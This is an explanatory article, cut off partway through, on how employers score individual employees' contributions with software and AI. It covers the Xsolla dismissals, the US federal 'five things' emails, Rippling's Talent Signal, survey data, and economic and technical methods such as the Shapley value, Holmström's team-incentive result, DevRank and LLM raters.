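# Scoring employees' contributions with AI: methods, incentives and errors

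## What contribution scoring is and who uses it

Contribution scoring turns the records of a person's work into a number or a rank, which the employer takes as a measure of how much that person contributed. Office work routinely leaves these records in computer systems, in the form of messages, document edits, closed support tickets, code changes, and questions to an AI chatbot. Simple systems count the records. Newer ones have a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, rate the quality or difficulty of the work itself. Scores can easily miss work that often leaves no record, such as advising a colleague or preventing a fault.

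Contribution scoring is older than the current language models. In August 2021 Aleksandr Agapitov, the founder of Xsolla, told about 150 employees by email that the company was not for them. Xsolla, which comes from the Russian city of Perm, handles payments inside online games. Agapitov wrote that his "big data team" had analysed the employees' activity in Jira (a task tracker), Confluence (an internal wiki), Gmail, chats, documents and dashboards, and had tagged them as "unengaged and unproductive". The email leaked, and Game World Observer's *Xsolla fires 150 employees using big data and AI analysis* (2021) includes a full translation. The Bell's *Top tech company uses AI to fire 30% of workforce* put the number at 147 of roughly 500 staff and reported that employees had not known about the system.

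### The four stages

In contribution scoring, an employer collects traces of employees' work, converts them into scores, ranks employees by score, and uses the ranking in a decision. Agapitov described all four steps in an interview with the news site Meduza, which Game World Observer summarised in English.

Xsolla logged activity on its work platforms. Agapitov said that the company looked only at those logs and so did not violate anyone's privacy, and that a person whose "digital footprint" was invisible should not work there. His team scored each employee on a 100-point scale using 30 measures, including writing and reading wiki articles, opening and closing task tickets, dashboard activity and taking part in internal meetings. WN Hub's *Xsolla founder on employee ratings and layoffs*, a fuller English version of the interview, adds that the team weighted the measures and allowed for different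 norms in different departments and roles. The team then sorted the list of employees. Agapitov and the press both spoke of AI, but he described a weighted sum of counts, which a spreadsheet could produce.

Who lost a job depended as much on the decision rule as on the score. Agapitov dismissed people from the bottom of the ranking up until their salaries added up to 10% of payroll. Cutting 10% of the people would have meant dismissing about 50, but because low-paid staff ranked near the bottom, he dismissed almost a third of the company. By his figures, the people he dismissed earned on average about a third of the company's mean salary, although he said the rating took no account of pay. Most of them worked in Perm; he let go six of 50 people in the United States and two of 12 in Asia. The published facts are consistent with lower-paid staff having done less, and also with measures such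 as reading about the company's plans suiting a manager's job better than an office administrator's.

A dismissed employee, speaking anonymously to the Russian gaming site DTF, said he had always assumed he was judged on finished tasks and his manager's opinion. According to Game World Observer's account of the interview, he claimed that staff were classed as unproductive if they had not read certain Confluence documents, and that only Agapitov and some senior executives could open the dashboards. Agapitov had planned a "digital mirror" to show employees how the system rated them, but it was not ready. The company may have dismissed fewer people than it emailed. PocketGamer.biz's *Xsolla lays off 150 staff members, CEO tweet sparks further outrage* reports, citing a Forbes Russia interview, that the company might keep 60 of the recipients.

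An employer doesn't have to go through all four stages. A firm might show a score to the employee and a coach without ranking anyone. Much less would then depend on the score than at Xsolla.

### Commits, pull requests and LLM raters

Programmers come up often in discussions of contribution scoring because their work leaves unusually orderly records. A team of programmers keeps one shared master copy of its program. A programmer who fixes the payment page, for example, saves her changes as a commit, which records the exact lines she added and deleted, her name, the time and a short note. She then opens a pull request, which asks her colleagues to review the change before anyone merges it into the master copy. They comment, may ask for corrections, and approve it. The team then has a dated record of who wrote what, who reviewed it and how long each step took.

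The crudest scores are counts of those records, such as commits per month, lines per commit or pull requests merged. Counting commits gives equal credit to an afternoon of routine renaming and a week spent hunting one obscure fault if each ends in a single commit, and counting lines may well favour the renaming. With an LLM rater, the employer instead gives a large language model the change itself and a scoring guide (for instance, to rate the difficulty from 1 to 5 and give reasons), and the model returns a rating. The same method works on support emails, sales calls and reports, which is why scoring has spread beyond jobs with countable output. The rating is still based only on the recorded work, so if one person works out a repair at a whiteboard and a colleague types it in, the commit carries the colleague's name.

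### Neighbouring practices

Activity monitoring only collects data. A firm that logs when staff arrive or which websites they open scores them only when it turns the log into a rating. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a brief by the European Commission's research service, distinguishes monitoring from management by algorithm. Monitoring is clearly more common. Employers automatically record the working hours of 37% of EU workers and use cards to track the entry, exit or movement of 36%. Around 14% of workers are under camera surveillance, and employers monitor the internet use of a similar share.

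Team productivity statistics use the same traces of work as contribution scoring but don't rate individuals. A software department might report that it merged 400 pull requests last month and took two days on average to review each one. Each pull request names its author, so the employer could regroup the figures by person in about a minute, and only its own restraint prevents this.

Managers also use AI to write reviews. A manager who has already judged an employee and asks ChatGPT to word the review is using it as a writing aid. If she instead pastes in six months of his messages and asks how he compares with the rest of the team, she is using it as an LLM rater, without a fixed scale and probably without anyone else knowing. Surveys of managers tend to count both uses together.

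### The federal emails and Talent Signal

In February 2025 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, emailed federal workers to ask for about five bullet points on what they had accomplished the previous week. Elon Musk, who was then leading the cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), had announced the email on X and said he would treat a failure to reply as a resignation. Three sources with knowledge of the system told NBC that the replies would go into a large language model to determine whether each person's work was mission-critical. NBC Bay Area's *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers* reports that this was also why OPM had asked staff not to send links or attachments. Under the reported plan, employees would describe their own work, so the usual collection of traces would be unnecessary. The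 plan would also assess whether a job was necessary rather than how much the employee contributed, although someone can do little in a necessary job or excel in an unnecessary one.

Musk denied the report. "No LLM needed here," he wrote in a post that Baio quotes in *DOGE could use AI to assess federal employees's responses*, and he called the email a check that the employee had a pulse. Later evidence falls somewhere between the report and his denial. Scott Kupor, who became OPM's director in July 2025, described the use of AI on the replies as "very light" and probably limited to summaries, in an interview FedScoop published as *OPM's Scott Kupor*. He was two weeks into the job and sounded unsure, so his account is weak evidence about what happened in February. OPM ended the scheme in August, as Reuters reported in *Trump administration formally axes Elon Musk's 'five things' email* (2025).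 By then Kupor had called the processing of replies "very manual". A similar demand appeared in November 2026, when technology staff at the General Services Administration were ordered to email a summary of their work every day. The order, which Boggioni relays from the Washington Sun in *DOGE holdover threatens 'adverse action' against federal workers in email order* (2026), does not involve a score.

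A commercial product had by then gone further than anything OPM is known to have done. In 2024 Rippling, which sells personnel and payroll software, launched Talent Signal, which rates new hires on their first 90 days of work. Rippling's launch post, *Meet Talent Signal*, lists source code as the input for engineers and customer emails and chats for support agents, with call transcripts for sales staff to follow soon. The software gives each person a signal, such as "High Potential" or "Pay Attention", and those two come with a report that links to examples the manager can check.

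In *Can AI Do Performance Reviews?*, the industry analyst Josh Bersin explains more of the method. The software has the employee's job level but no data on age, tenure or gender. It rates performance against a rubric that Rippling developed from client data, and customers can add a rubric for their own company values. It also looks for behaviour that high performers share and judges everyone else by it, so if the best salespeople are all inquisitive, inquisitiveness becomes part of the standard. A habit that top sellers share may have nothing to do with why they sell, however. Finally, the software ranks people in a team within the same function and job level.

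Rippling presents Talent Signal as one input among several and writes that it will never replace a manager in assessing the whole employee. The company trained the early version on data from thousands of employees at Rippling and some test customers. The launch post calls the results "promising" but gives no accuracy figures.

Bersin writes that Meta and Atlassian both grade their engineers on code quality, but doesn't explain the method or what the grades affect. After Musk bought Twitter, he tried a cruder approach and had the remaining staff print out pages of code from the past month to show him in person. NBC Bay Area, citing The Verge, reported that the company gave up on the code reviews and had managers rank their people instead.

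### How common it is

Surveys mostly measure algorithmic management, a broader category than contribution scoring. It covers software that does part of a manager's job, even if that is only drawing up shift rosters. The results vary with the definition and with who answers. For the EU, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) lists one 2024 survey in which 14.5% of firms use such software, another in which it affects 42.3% of workers, and a third in which it affects 51.3%.

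About 9% of EU workers face both monitoring of their activity on digital tools and automatic evaluation, in which software benchmarks or rewards them, according to *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025). This is probably the most useful figure for office work. It comes from telephone interviews with 70,316 people across all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025. The combination is most common in finance and insurance. The figure could be too high as an estimate of contribution scoring, because an employer may do both without using the monitoring data in the evaluation. It could also be too low, because workers cannot report a system they don't know about, and Xsolla's staff did not know about theirs.

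The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 managers in six countries for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). About 90% of firms in the United States used software to evaluate workers, compared with an average of 35% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 11% in Japan, according to the OECD's summary brief, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* "Evaluating" here covers setting targets, rewarding good performance, sanctioning poor performance and keeping a leaderboard. The software need not involve AI, so a sales target in a database would count. The American answers also look oddly uniform. More than three-quarters of US managers reported at least ten of the fifteen tools on the OECD's list, and very few reported fewer than eight, so some may have said yes to everything.

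In the same survey, 55% of firms in the United States monitored workers' conversations and communications, compared with 6% in the European countries and 8% in Japan. These figures come from *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a statement by TUAC, the body that represents trade unions at the OECD.

Public bodies ran the surveys above, but the higher and more quotable numbers about AI and dismissals come from résumé-help websites that paid for their own polling. Resume Builder polled 1,342 US managers in June 2025 for *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*. About 65% used AI at work, and nearly all of those used it for decisions about their staff. Within that group, 91% used it to assess performance, 78% to determine raises and 66% to determine layoffs. Roughly four in ten of all the managers polled therefore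 used AI to determine layoffs.

In July 2026 a similar company, ResumeTemplates.com, surveyed 1,000 US managers who worked at firms with more than 500 employees and already used AI for decisions about the people under them. *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026) reports that 59% used AI for layoff decisions and 43% at least occasionally let AI make one with no human review. Because of how the sample was chosen, the "3 in 5" in the title is not a share of managers in general. Among those who used AI for layoffs, 80% had it weigh performance and productivity scores, but the published results do not show where those scores came from.

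### Why employers want it

In arguing for contribution scoring, employers first point to the faults of the existing method. Rippling says an employee's assessment too often depends on one manager's subjective judgement. Many firms try to correct for this with calibration, in which managers compare their ratings and adjust them to a common standard. But calibration can favour the teams of managers who argue loudly. A standard assessment based on the work would help quieter managers' teams. Rippling adds that most companies take nearly a year to form a solid view of a new hire, which is a long time for someone who is struggling to go without help. Bersin mentions proximity bias, the tendency to favour the people a manager sees most, and argues that managers already judge people on performance metrics and teamwork, only less systematically.

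Remote work makes this harder. A manager who rarely meets her staff has little to go on except the traces of their work and her own impressions. Agapitov accused the recipients of his email of not always being present when they worked from home. President Trump defended the federal emails on similar grounds, claiming that some employees never showed up and that nobody knew whether they worked for the government.

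Company size is another reason to use scoring. Agapitov said that he could talk to 50 managers and sort them out himself, but could not do that with 500 people. A company with offices on three continents has to compare employees whom no single person knows, and a common measure seems better than none. Agapitov also claimed that dismissal by algorithm was "as unbiased as possible" and easier to defend than dismissal by a manager acting on personal views.

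These arguments deserve weight, since a flawed score can still be better than an inattentive manager's judgment. There is less evidence that scores actually are better than managers. Rippling was selling a product, Bersin had shared a stage with its chief operating officer at the launch, and Agapitov was defending 147 dismissals. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers thought algorithmic tools had improved their decisions, but they were assessing themselves. US managers commonly thought the tools reduced bias, while managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase. Also, if every office uses the same measure, any kind of work it undervalues will be undervalued in all of them.

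Some employers reject the premise of contribution scoring. When Kupor ended the federal emails, he told Reuters that managers are accountable for knowing what their team members are working on and have many other tools to find out.

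## Deciding what counts as a contribution

Before an employer can score contributions, someone has to decide what a contribution is. It is usually defined as the work people do, the things they make, the effect of those things, or the part of that effect that depends on one person. Scores for the same project can differ greatly depending on which definition is used.

### Activity, output, outcome and marginal contribution

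In an invented example, an online shop loses many customers at its payment page. Three employees rebuild the page. A designs a version with fewer steps, B writes all the code, and C reviews it and finds a fault that would have charged some customers twice. After the launch, sales rise by €16,000 a month.

Activity is the work the three did, which was B's 40 commits, A's sketches and C's comments on the pull request. Output is what that work produced, here one working payment page. Outcome is the difference the page made, which was fewer abandoned purchases and an extra €16,000 a month. A person's marginal contribution is the part of the outcome that the shop would have lost if that person had not taken part.

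B could have written the same page in ten commits or in eighty. The team could have released a flawless page and sold nothing extra if customers were leaving over delivery charges. Sales might have risen only because a competitor's site was down. Employers often reward such luck. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, cites evidence that many chief executives' contracts fail to filter it out. Programmers also don't usually choose their projects, and one assigned the delivery-note template has no chance of adding €16,000 a month.

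An employee's activity is easy to attribute but only loosely related to value. Employers want outcomes, but those result from several people's work and some luck. Nearly all of Xsolla's 30 measures tracked activity.

### What AI tools did to the gap

AI coding tools have widened the gap between activity and output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code. They looked at three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code while the developer supervises; and autonomous agents that work on a task alone and then submit a pull request. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because many developers in the same period could have been using AI without leaving any public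 sign of it.

Developers who adopted all three generations made 180% more commits, worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, which are packaged versions of a program that people can install. The number of lines of code rose to about 17 times its earlier level.

The 180% rise in commits includes the effect of autonomous agents, but the 30% rise in releases does not. *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood's MIT Sloan article on the study, notes that the researchers did not calculate the agents' effect on releases because agents cannot release software themselves. Without agents, the rise in commits is 140%, which is a fairer comparison with the 30%. The release estimate also covers only the minority of developers who had published a release in the weeks before they adopted a tool, and the main data include only public projects. The gap is wide enough that it probably remains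 despite these limitations.

Demirer and colleagues also looked for a change in outcomes in four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, slightly in Google Play and hardly at all in SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The researchers can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or whether users need longer to find them.

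Their explanation for the shrinking gains is that each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing a change or deciding that a program is ready. Suppose that AI multiplies the code arriving at some stage by A while the human effort there stays the same. In their model the output of that stage is then multiplied by

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

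Here θ is the weight of the incoming code in the stage's output, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more code can replace human effort. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, a low value that makes ρ equal to −3. If θ were one half (an illustrative value), doubling the code would raise the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%.

An employer who ranks programmers by commits therefore credits the work that AI has made plentiful, and gives little or no credit for the reviewing that the other work has to wait for. B could triple her commits with an agent, but the shop would gain little until C had time to review them. A programmer who adopted an agent in March would also outrank an equally good colleague who waited until June.

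### Why joint work resists division

In 1972, the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz explained why individual contributions can be hard to measure, using the example of two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck together. The weight they load in a day is easy to measure, but it does not show how much each man contributed, because neither could have lifted the load alone. They called this team production and argued that firms exist partly to deal with it. In a firm, somebody specialises in watching what each worker puts in and keeps whatever remains after wages, which gives that person a reason to watch carefully.

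Employers can watch inputs as a substitute for measuring results, and software that collects commits and messages makes this easier. However, *Marginal Productivity Analysis in Teams*, a reply to the two economists, distinguishes cases where each person's product is difficult to measure in practice from cases where it is impossible to measure in principle, because the workers produce something together that none of them produces separately.

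The payment page shows the difference. Suppose the shop somehow knew how much every possible team would have added to monthly sales. B alone would have added €4,000. A and B, without a reviewer, would have added €10,000, and B and C, without a designer, €8,000. All three together added €16,000. Any team without B would have added nothing, because nobody would have built the page.

Even with perfect information, only 4 of a project's 16 units of value can be credited to one person, B. Adding A's design to B's work brings 6 more, adding C's review brings 4, and the last 2 appear only when all three work together. A score based on commits credits B with all 16.

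One alternative, often called leave-one-out, is to calculate what the team would lose without each member. Without A the result falls from 16 to 8, so A's figure is 8. B's is 16 and C's is 6. These figures are sensible if the shop wants to know how much a resignation would reduce the result. They don't work as shares, because they add up to 30 and there is only 16 to divide. The calculation counts joint value once for every person it depends on, so the 6 that A and B create together appears in full in both their figures.

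The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, always adds up to the total. Imagine the team members joining one at a time, and credit each person with the amount by which the result rises when they join. Then do this for every possible order and take each person's average. Three people can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
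| A, B, C | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| **Average** | **3.67** | **9.67** | **2.67** |

Splitting each piece of joint value equally among the people who created it gives the same numbers. B gets her own 4, half of the 6 she made with A, half of the 4 she made with C, and a third of the last 2, which comes to 9.67. The equal split is a convention. A could argue that any competent programmer could have done B's work and that the design was the rare part, and the seven numbers aren't enough to determine whether A is right.

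In practice an employer observes only one of those numbers, the 16, and at best estimates the rest. A team of ten has 1,023 possible combinations of members. Small errors in the estimates matter, too. If somebody puts the unreviewed page, which never existed, at 12 instead of 10, C's share falls by a quarter, from 2.67 to 2. The calculation also leaves out replacement. If C had been away, the shop would probably have found another reviewer, and C's contribution compared with that substitute may be far smaller than C's contribution compared with nobody. Co-authors of scientific papers have similar trouble dividing credit.

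### Holmström's result on sharing a team's output

An employer can avoid dividing the credit by paying the team a share of what it earns, but this creates an incentive problem. Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that if an employer can observe only a team's total output, no rule that pays out exactly that total gives every member a reason to work as hard as would be best for the group.

Suppose an extra evening of reviewing by C would add €900 to the result, and C would do it for €500. The evening is worth working, but under an equal three-way split C would receive only €300 and so would not work it. The shop could raise C's share to 60%, which would bring C €540, but A and B would then have 40% between them and even less reason to stay late. For all three to weigh an extra hour properly, each would have to receive the whole of every extra euro, so the shop would have to pay out three euros for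 each one earned.

This simple version covers only rules under which pay rises smoothly with output, not rules with jumps, such as a bonus at some threshold. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), lecture notes that fill in the gaps in Holmström's proof, covers those too. Suppose a team of three is working at the best possible level of effort, and one member slacks off until output falls by €100. That member has saved roughly €100 worth of effort, since at the best level the burden of the last bit of work about equals the value of the output it adds. Nobody can tell who slacked, so to make slacking unprofitable the rule must cut each member's pay by at least about €100, or €300 in total. But output fell by only €100, and a rule that always pays out the full total can cut total pay by only that much.

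Holmström's solution is to pay the team less than the full value of its output. Each member gets a fixed sum if the team reaches the best possible output and nothing if it falls short. The sums cover each member's effort but add up to less than the output, and someone outside the team keeps the rest. According to VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm*, Holmström departs from Alchian and Demsetz in arguing that shareholders are useful even if they never monitor anyone, because the firm does not have to give all its profit to the team.

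Few employers would adopt that scheme literally. Border's version leaves out luck, but in a real shop one slow month would cost three people their pay. The theorem also assumes that people care only about money and effort, and leaves out reputation, which Holmström modelled separately as a reason to work hard on a fixed wage. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that later economists found rules that share out everything and still come close to the best effort in many cases.

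For contribution scoring, the theorem's most important condition is that the employer sees only the total. An accurate individual score would remove that condition, which is a good reason to want one, but an inaccurate score creates a new problem by distorting incentives. If the shop paid by commits, only B would have a reason to work, although A and C together account for 12 of the 16.

### Untraced work

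The calculations above also assumed that the team had three members. Suppose a colleague, D, had told A over lunch that returning customers hated retyping their address, and this remark led to the new design. D made no commits and wrote no comments, so D would not be listed as a team member. The Shapley value divides the result only among the people listed, so D would get no credit.

Preventing a fault is hard to credit for a different reason. The records include C's comment about the double charge, but not the incident it prevented. If C had missed the fault, B might have spent a night fixing it after customers complained. The records would then include several more commits, an urgent ticket that B closed and some grateful messages, and most activity-based scores would rise.

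Records of work on open-source software, which volunteers and companies write in public, can omit contributions or credit the wrong person. A participant in *Invisible Labor in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2024) complained that in GitHub's list of a project's contributors "only commits count", which leaves out reporting bugs, sorting through other people's reports, reviewing code and translating. Others described people who took their work, altered it slightly and committed it under their own names.

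*Invisible Labor* (2025) uses a classification by Kaplan that extends beyond programming to teamwork, emotional labour, administrative work such as scheduling meetings, and looking after the office, such as cleaning up after a party. The paper argues that contributors who do this work miss out on career advancement because outsiders cannot see what they did. A manager sees more than an outsider does, so the effect may be weaker inside a company, unless the company replaces the manager's observations with a score drawn from the same records outsiders see.

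Some work goes unrecorded only because of the tool's design. GitHub has gradually added bug reports, pull requests and discussions to the activity chart on each developer's profile. An employer could capture more work by having an LLM rater read the chat logs, but this would increase monitoring and still miss D's remark at lunch.

### What developers say productivity is

In 2021 software researchers published the SPACE framework, partly to argue against relying on any single measure of productivity. The letters stand for satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow (being able to work without interruptions or delays). Each part can apply to a person, a team or a system. To assess code review, an employer might ask programmers whether they feel overloaded with reviews, count how many each completes, and judge how thoughtful the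 comments are.

The framework advises against ever using activity counts alone to make decisions about individuals or teams. For example, when companies sent programmers home during the pandemic, some counts, such as commits, went up, while surveys and interviews found that some of the same workforce was struggling. A rising count may mean better tools or long hours spent making up for poor planning.

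SPACE is better for showing an employer what a measure leaves out than for producing a score. It has no weights, so it cannot rank two people when one completes more reviews and the other writes better ones. An employer who wants a single number has to choose the weights, which means deciding what the company values. Satisfaction is especially unsuited to a contribution score, since a programmer's unhappiness may matter a great deal to the company without making her contribution any smaller.

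Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commit*, put similar questions about GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to developers at the American bank BNY Mellon. Nearly 3,000 responded. While 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with the tool, around 60% thought it saved them less than an hour a week. The two answers had a correlation of 0.34, so satisfaction accounts for only about 12% of the variation in reported time savings. Nearly 400 people were very satisfied but reported saving no more than half an hour a week, and more than 100 reported saving over two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied. A company could therefore have reached quite different verdicts on Copilot depending on which question it asked.

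The researchers then interviewed 11 developers and managers and identified six factors: self-sufficiency, frustration and mental load, the rate and quality of finished tasks, ease of peer review, technical expertise, and a sense of owning the work. The benefits of expertise and ownership appear slowly. One developer explained that whoever wrote most of a program knows where to look when it breaks. A monthly score would not capture this, and could even rise when a junior programmer accepts working code from an AI tool without learning how it works. Another interviewee estimated that 70–80% of time goes to reading code and 10–20% to writing it, which suggests that commits reflect little of a programmer's week.

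The interviews come from a single company, and the questions were about the value of a tool, not about how to judge a colleague. Developers also have an interest in measures that make them look good. Still, one developer gave a definition that most employers would accept, which was how critical the work is and how the company benefits from it. A manager in the same study said the company found these things hard to quantify.

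### Whether an imperfect measure beats none

Employers can reply that every measure has faults and that a rough one is better than none. Economic theory gives this some support. Holmström's 1979 informativeness principle holds that pay should depend on any signal that adds information about what a worker did, with less weight on noisier signals. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also cites a field study by the economist Edward Lazear, in which output per worker rose by 44% when a car-glass company switched from fixed pay to pay per piece. About half the gain came from the same workers producing more, and the rest from more productive people choosing to work there.

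The principle holds in that simple form only when a job involves one kind of effort. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a job includes one task that is easy to measure and another that is hard to measure, rewarding the first can pull effort away from the second, and the best contract may ignore some of the available information. Their result fits a field experiment in Chinese factories, where output rose and quality fell after the factories introduced a bonus for each piece. It also fits the finding that piece rates are common in jobs with a narrow routine, while jobs with varied duties more often pay a fixed salary. Fitting car glass is fairly close to the ideal case for measurement because it is mostly one person's work and easy to count, whereas designing, coding and reviewing a payment page is far from it.

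Random errors shrink as the employer collects more data. But a commit count is also wrong in a consistent direction, so after ten years of data it would still give A and C no credit.

Without any measure, the shop in the payment-page example might credit each of the three people with an equal 5.33. Judged against the Shapley values, the equal split is off by 8.67 in total and the commit share by 12.67, so the shop would do better not to measure. But the commit share could easily have been the closer of the two. If B alone had been worth 14 and each colleague had added 1, the commit share would be off by 2 and the equal split by 17.33. Which is better depends on how much the three needed one another, and the commit records don't show that.

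## Turning commits, messages and documents into a score

To score employees, an employer collects traces of their work, matches accounts to people, removes noise, scores each item, adds up the scores, adjusts the totals for role and time, and ranks the staff. Several choices in this process that look like technical details can change who ranks highest.

### Collecting traces and matching them to people

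The employer can collect metadata, such as who messaged whom and when, or the content of the work. Metadata takes less computation to process and is less intrusive, but a rater needs the content to judge whether a quick answer was also a good one.

The employer also has to decide how to date the work. In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, a study of 16,223 software engineers at Microsoft, Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) dated each pull request by the week in which the engineer created it. Had they used the merge date, an engineer's weekly count would have depended partly on how quickly colleagues reviewed the change. They treated weeks with less than 10 hours of computer activity as leave and dropped them. They also dropped engineers who had completed no pull requests in 43 weeks, because the zero probably reflected missing data, such as contributions to open-source projects.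 An employer has to score such people too, and their score will be zero unless somebody looks into it.

Matching traces to people is difficult because Git, the program most teams use to store commits, labels each one with whatever name and email address the programmer entered on that computer. A programmer who enters different details on two computers can appear as two people who each did part of the work. *Trusting code in the wild* (2023), a study of programmers who use the language Rust, treated every GitHub account as a separate person and left out bots. That is a reasonable shortcut for studying strangers, but an employer has a staff list and can ask employees to confirm their own accounts. Asking them catches mistakes early and also lets them know that the scoring exists.

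### Removing noise

Apify, which makes software for collecting data from websites, built a bot to rank contributors to its code over a two-week period. Apify's *Who are your organization’s GitHub Champions?* reports that first place in one project went to Dependabot, a program that automatically proposes updates to the outside code a project relies on.

Known bots are easy to filter out. Harder cases include software-generated files, code copied from elsewhere, mass reformatting, and changes that a colleague reversed the next day. A strict filter stops a programmer from earning credit for 5,000 lines by pressing a formatting button, but it also discards some real work, such as reversing a bad change. The alternative is to keep everything and rely on the scoring step to give trivial items almost nothing. Strict rules are easier to explain to an employee who disputes a score. Either way, the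 employer should settle on its rules before looking at anybody's total. Otherwise it can keep adjusting them until the ranking matches what managers already believed.

### Weighted counts

The simplest way to score items is to give every item of the same type the same number of points. Apify gave 1 point for closing an issue (a recorded bug or task), 0.75 for reviewing a pull request and 0.5 for opening one. Two invented programmers, Ana and Ben, show how much depends on those numbers:

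| | Issues closed | Reviews | Pull requests | Score with weights 1, 0.75, 0.5 | Score with weights 1, 0.25, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 4 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| Ben | 4 | 24 | 6 | 25 | 16 |

Ben leads by six points under Apify's weights, and Ana leads by seven under the other set. If an issue is worth 1, a review r and a pull request p, Ben leads when r is greater than 0.3 × (1 + p). With p at 0.5, the two tie when a review is worth 0.45. Whether a review is worth more than that can't be determined from their records, so whoever sets the weight decides who ranks higher.

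Apify's results were probably just as sensitive to the weights. Its chief technology officer did 81 reviews in the two weeks, which earned 60.75 points. A colleague with 40 reviews, 8 closed issues and 11 pull requests got 43.5. Under the second set of weights, the colleague would have 29 points and the officer's reviews would earn only 20.25, so the officer would need almost nine points from other work to stay ahead. Apify meant the exercise as a celebration and wrote that metrics never reflect the full reality. It also jokingly suggested that winners mention the result when negotiating a promotion.

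The main argument for weighted counts is that anyone can check them by hand. An employee who disagrees with her score can point to the weight she objects to. Weighted counts have the same weakness as commit counts, because a quick issue adds as much to the score as a hard one.

### Network measures

Network measures give more credit for work that other work depends on. The best known is PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages by the links that point to them. DevRank, a 2018 method, applies the idea to functions, the named blocks of code that make up a program. When one function calls another to do part of its job, DevRank treats the call roughly as PageRank treats a link.

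In the standard formula, the rank of function i is

R(i) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ R(j)/L(j).

N is the number of functions, and the sum runs over every function j that calls i. L(j) is the number of functions that j calls, and each gets an equal share of j's rank. The constant d is usually 0.85. The result is the share of time a reader would spend on each function if she followed a random call 85% of the time and otherwise jumped to a random function in the program. She always jumps from a function that calls nothing.

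Suppose a shop's program has cart, invoice and refund functions, each of which calls a fourth function that rounds prices to the nearest cent. The formula gives the rounding function a rank of 0.54 and each of the others 0.15. DevRank then calculates values for the commits that built the functions, and then for the developers who made the commits. A programmer who wrote ten lines of rounding code could therefore score more than three times as high as the author of the whole invoice function.

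That is sensible if the aim is to reward code that colleagues reuse, which a line count would miss. But customers use a payment page like the one that A, B and C rebuilt, and no other function calls it, so a pure network measure would rate it near the bottom. The 2018 method adds a separate estimate of a change's effect on development to try to correct for this sort of gap.

The network can also consist of people. *Graph-Based Machine Learning Improves Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2021) links programmers who have worked on the same parts of a program, and ranks a programmer highly if other highly ranked programmers work on the same code. It uses these rankings to predict which changes will introduce faults. If used to score staff, they would favour a junior programmer whose manager happened to put her on the central part of the program.

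In *Measuring Programmer Influence, Kinda Sorta*, Beck describes a version that needs no formula. He counted how many files each contributor to React, a toolkit for building web pages, had created, and how often other people later changed those files. He left out changes by the file's own author, a policy choice that he says could easily go the other way. The measure gives some odd results. If one programmer writes a long file and another splits it into several, later changes count towards the one who split it. A reader pointed out that somebody who creates files of expected test results, which colleagues must update after almost every change, would look very influential.

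IBM's SmallBlue applied the network approach to messages. It indexed more than 20 million emails and instant messages and mapped who was in touch with whom and what each person knew about. An employee could search for an expert on a subject and find the shortest chain of acquaintances to that person. Communications of the ACM's *Mine Your Business* reports that IBM had used it to connect its 410,000 employees since 2007. IBM built it to find experts, but an employer could also use the same map to rank staff.

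### Models trained on expert judgements

With a trained model, experts supply the weights indirectly. They rate a sample of changes for difficulty or value. Software then measures features of each change, such as its length, the number of files involved and how tangled the code is, and finds the weights that best reproduce the experts' ratings. In the simplest form the model is

predicted rating = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …,

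where the x's are the features, and the fitting procedure picks the w's that make the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings as small as possible. The employer can then score thousands of changes that no expert has looked at.

This is a better source of weights than managers' guesses in a meeting, because the experts judge actual pieces of work and the employer can check how well the model predicts ratings that weren't used to train it. However, the model also undervalues whatever the experts undervalue, such as documentation. It can also go out of date. A model trained on code written before AI agents would have learned how length related to the experts' ratings before the surge in lines of code that Demirer and colleagues found.

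Collecting the judgements is laborious. For *Who is the Real Hero?* (2023), researchers labelled 1,398 commits from ten projects by hand just to test their scoring system, CValue, which combines four kinds of information about a change. CValue beat the simpler methods they compared it with, but that doesn't show that it agrees closely with the experts. It took an average of 83 seconds to analyse a commit, so a department that makes 1,000 commits a month would need about 23 hours of computing.

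### LLM raters and pairwise comparison

An LLM rater needs only the change, the task it was meant to accomplish and a rubric, with no training sample. The rubric might define 1 as a routine renaming, 3 as a new feature within one part of the program, and 5 as a fix for a fault whose cause lay in several systems at once. Unlike a weighted count, an LLM rater can take into account the long investigation behind a two-line change, if the ticket or the comments mention it.

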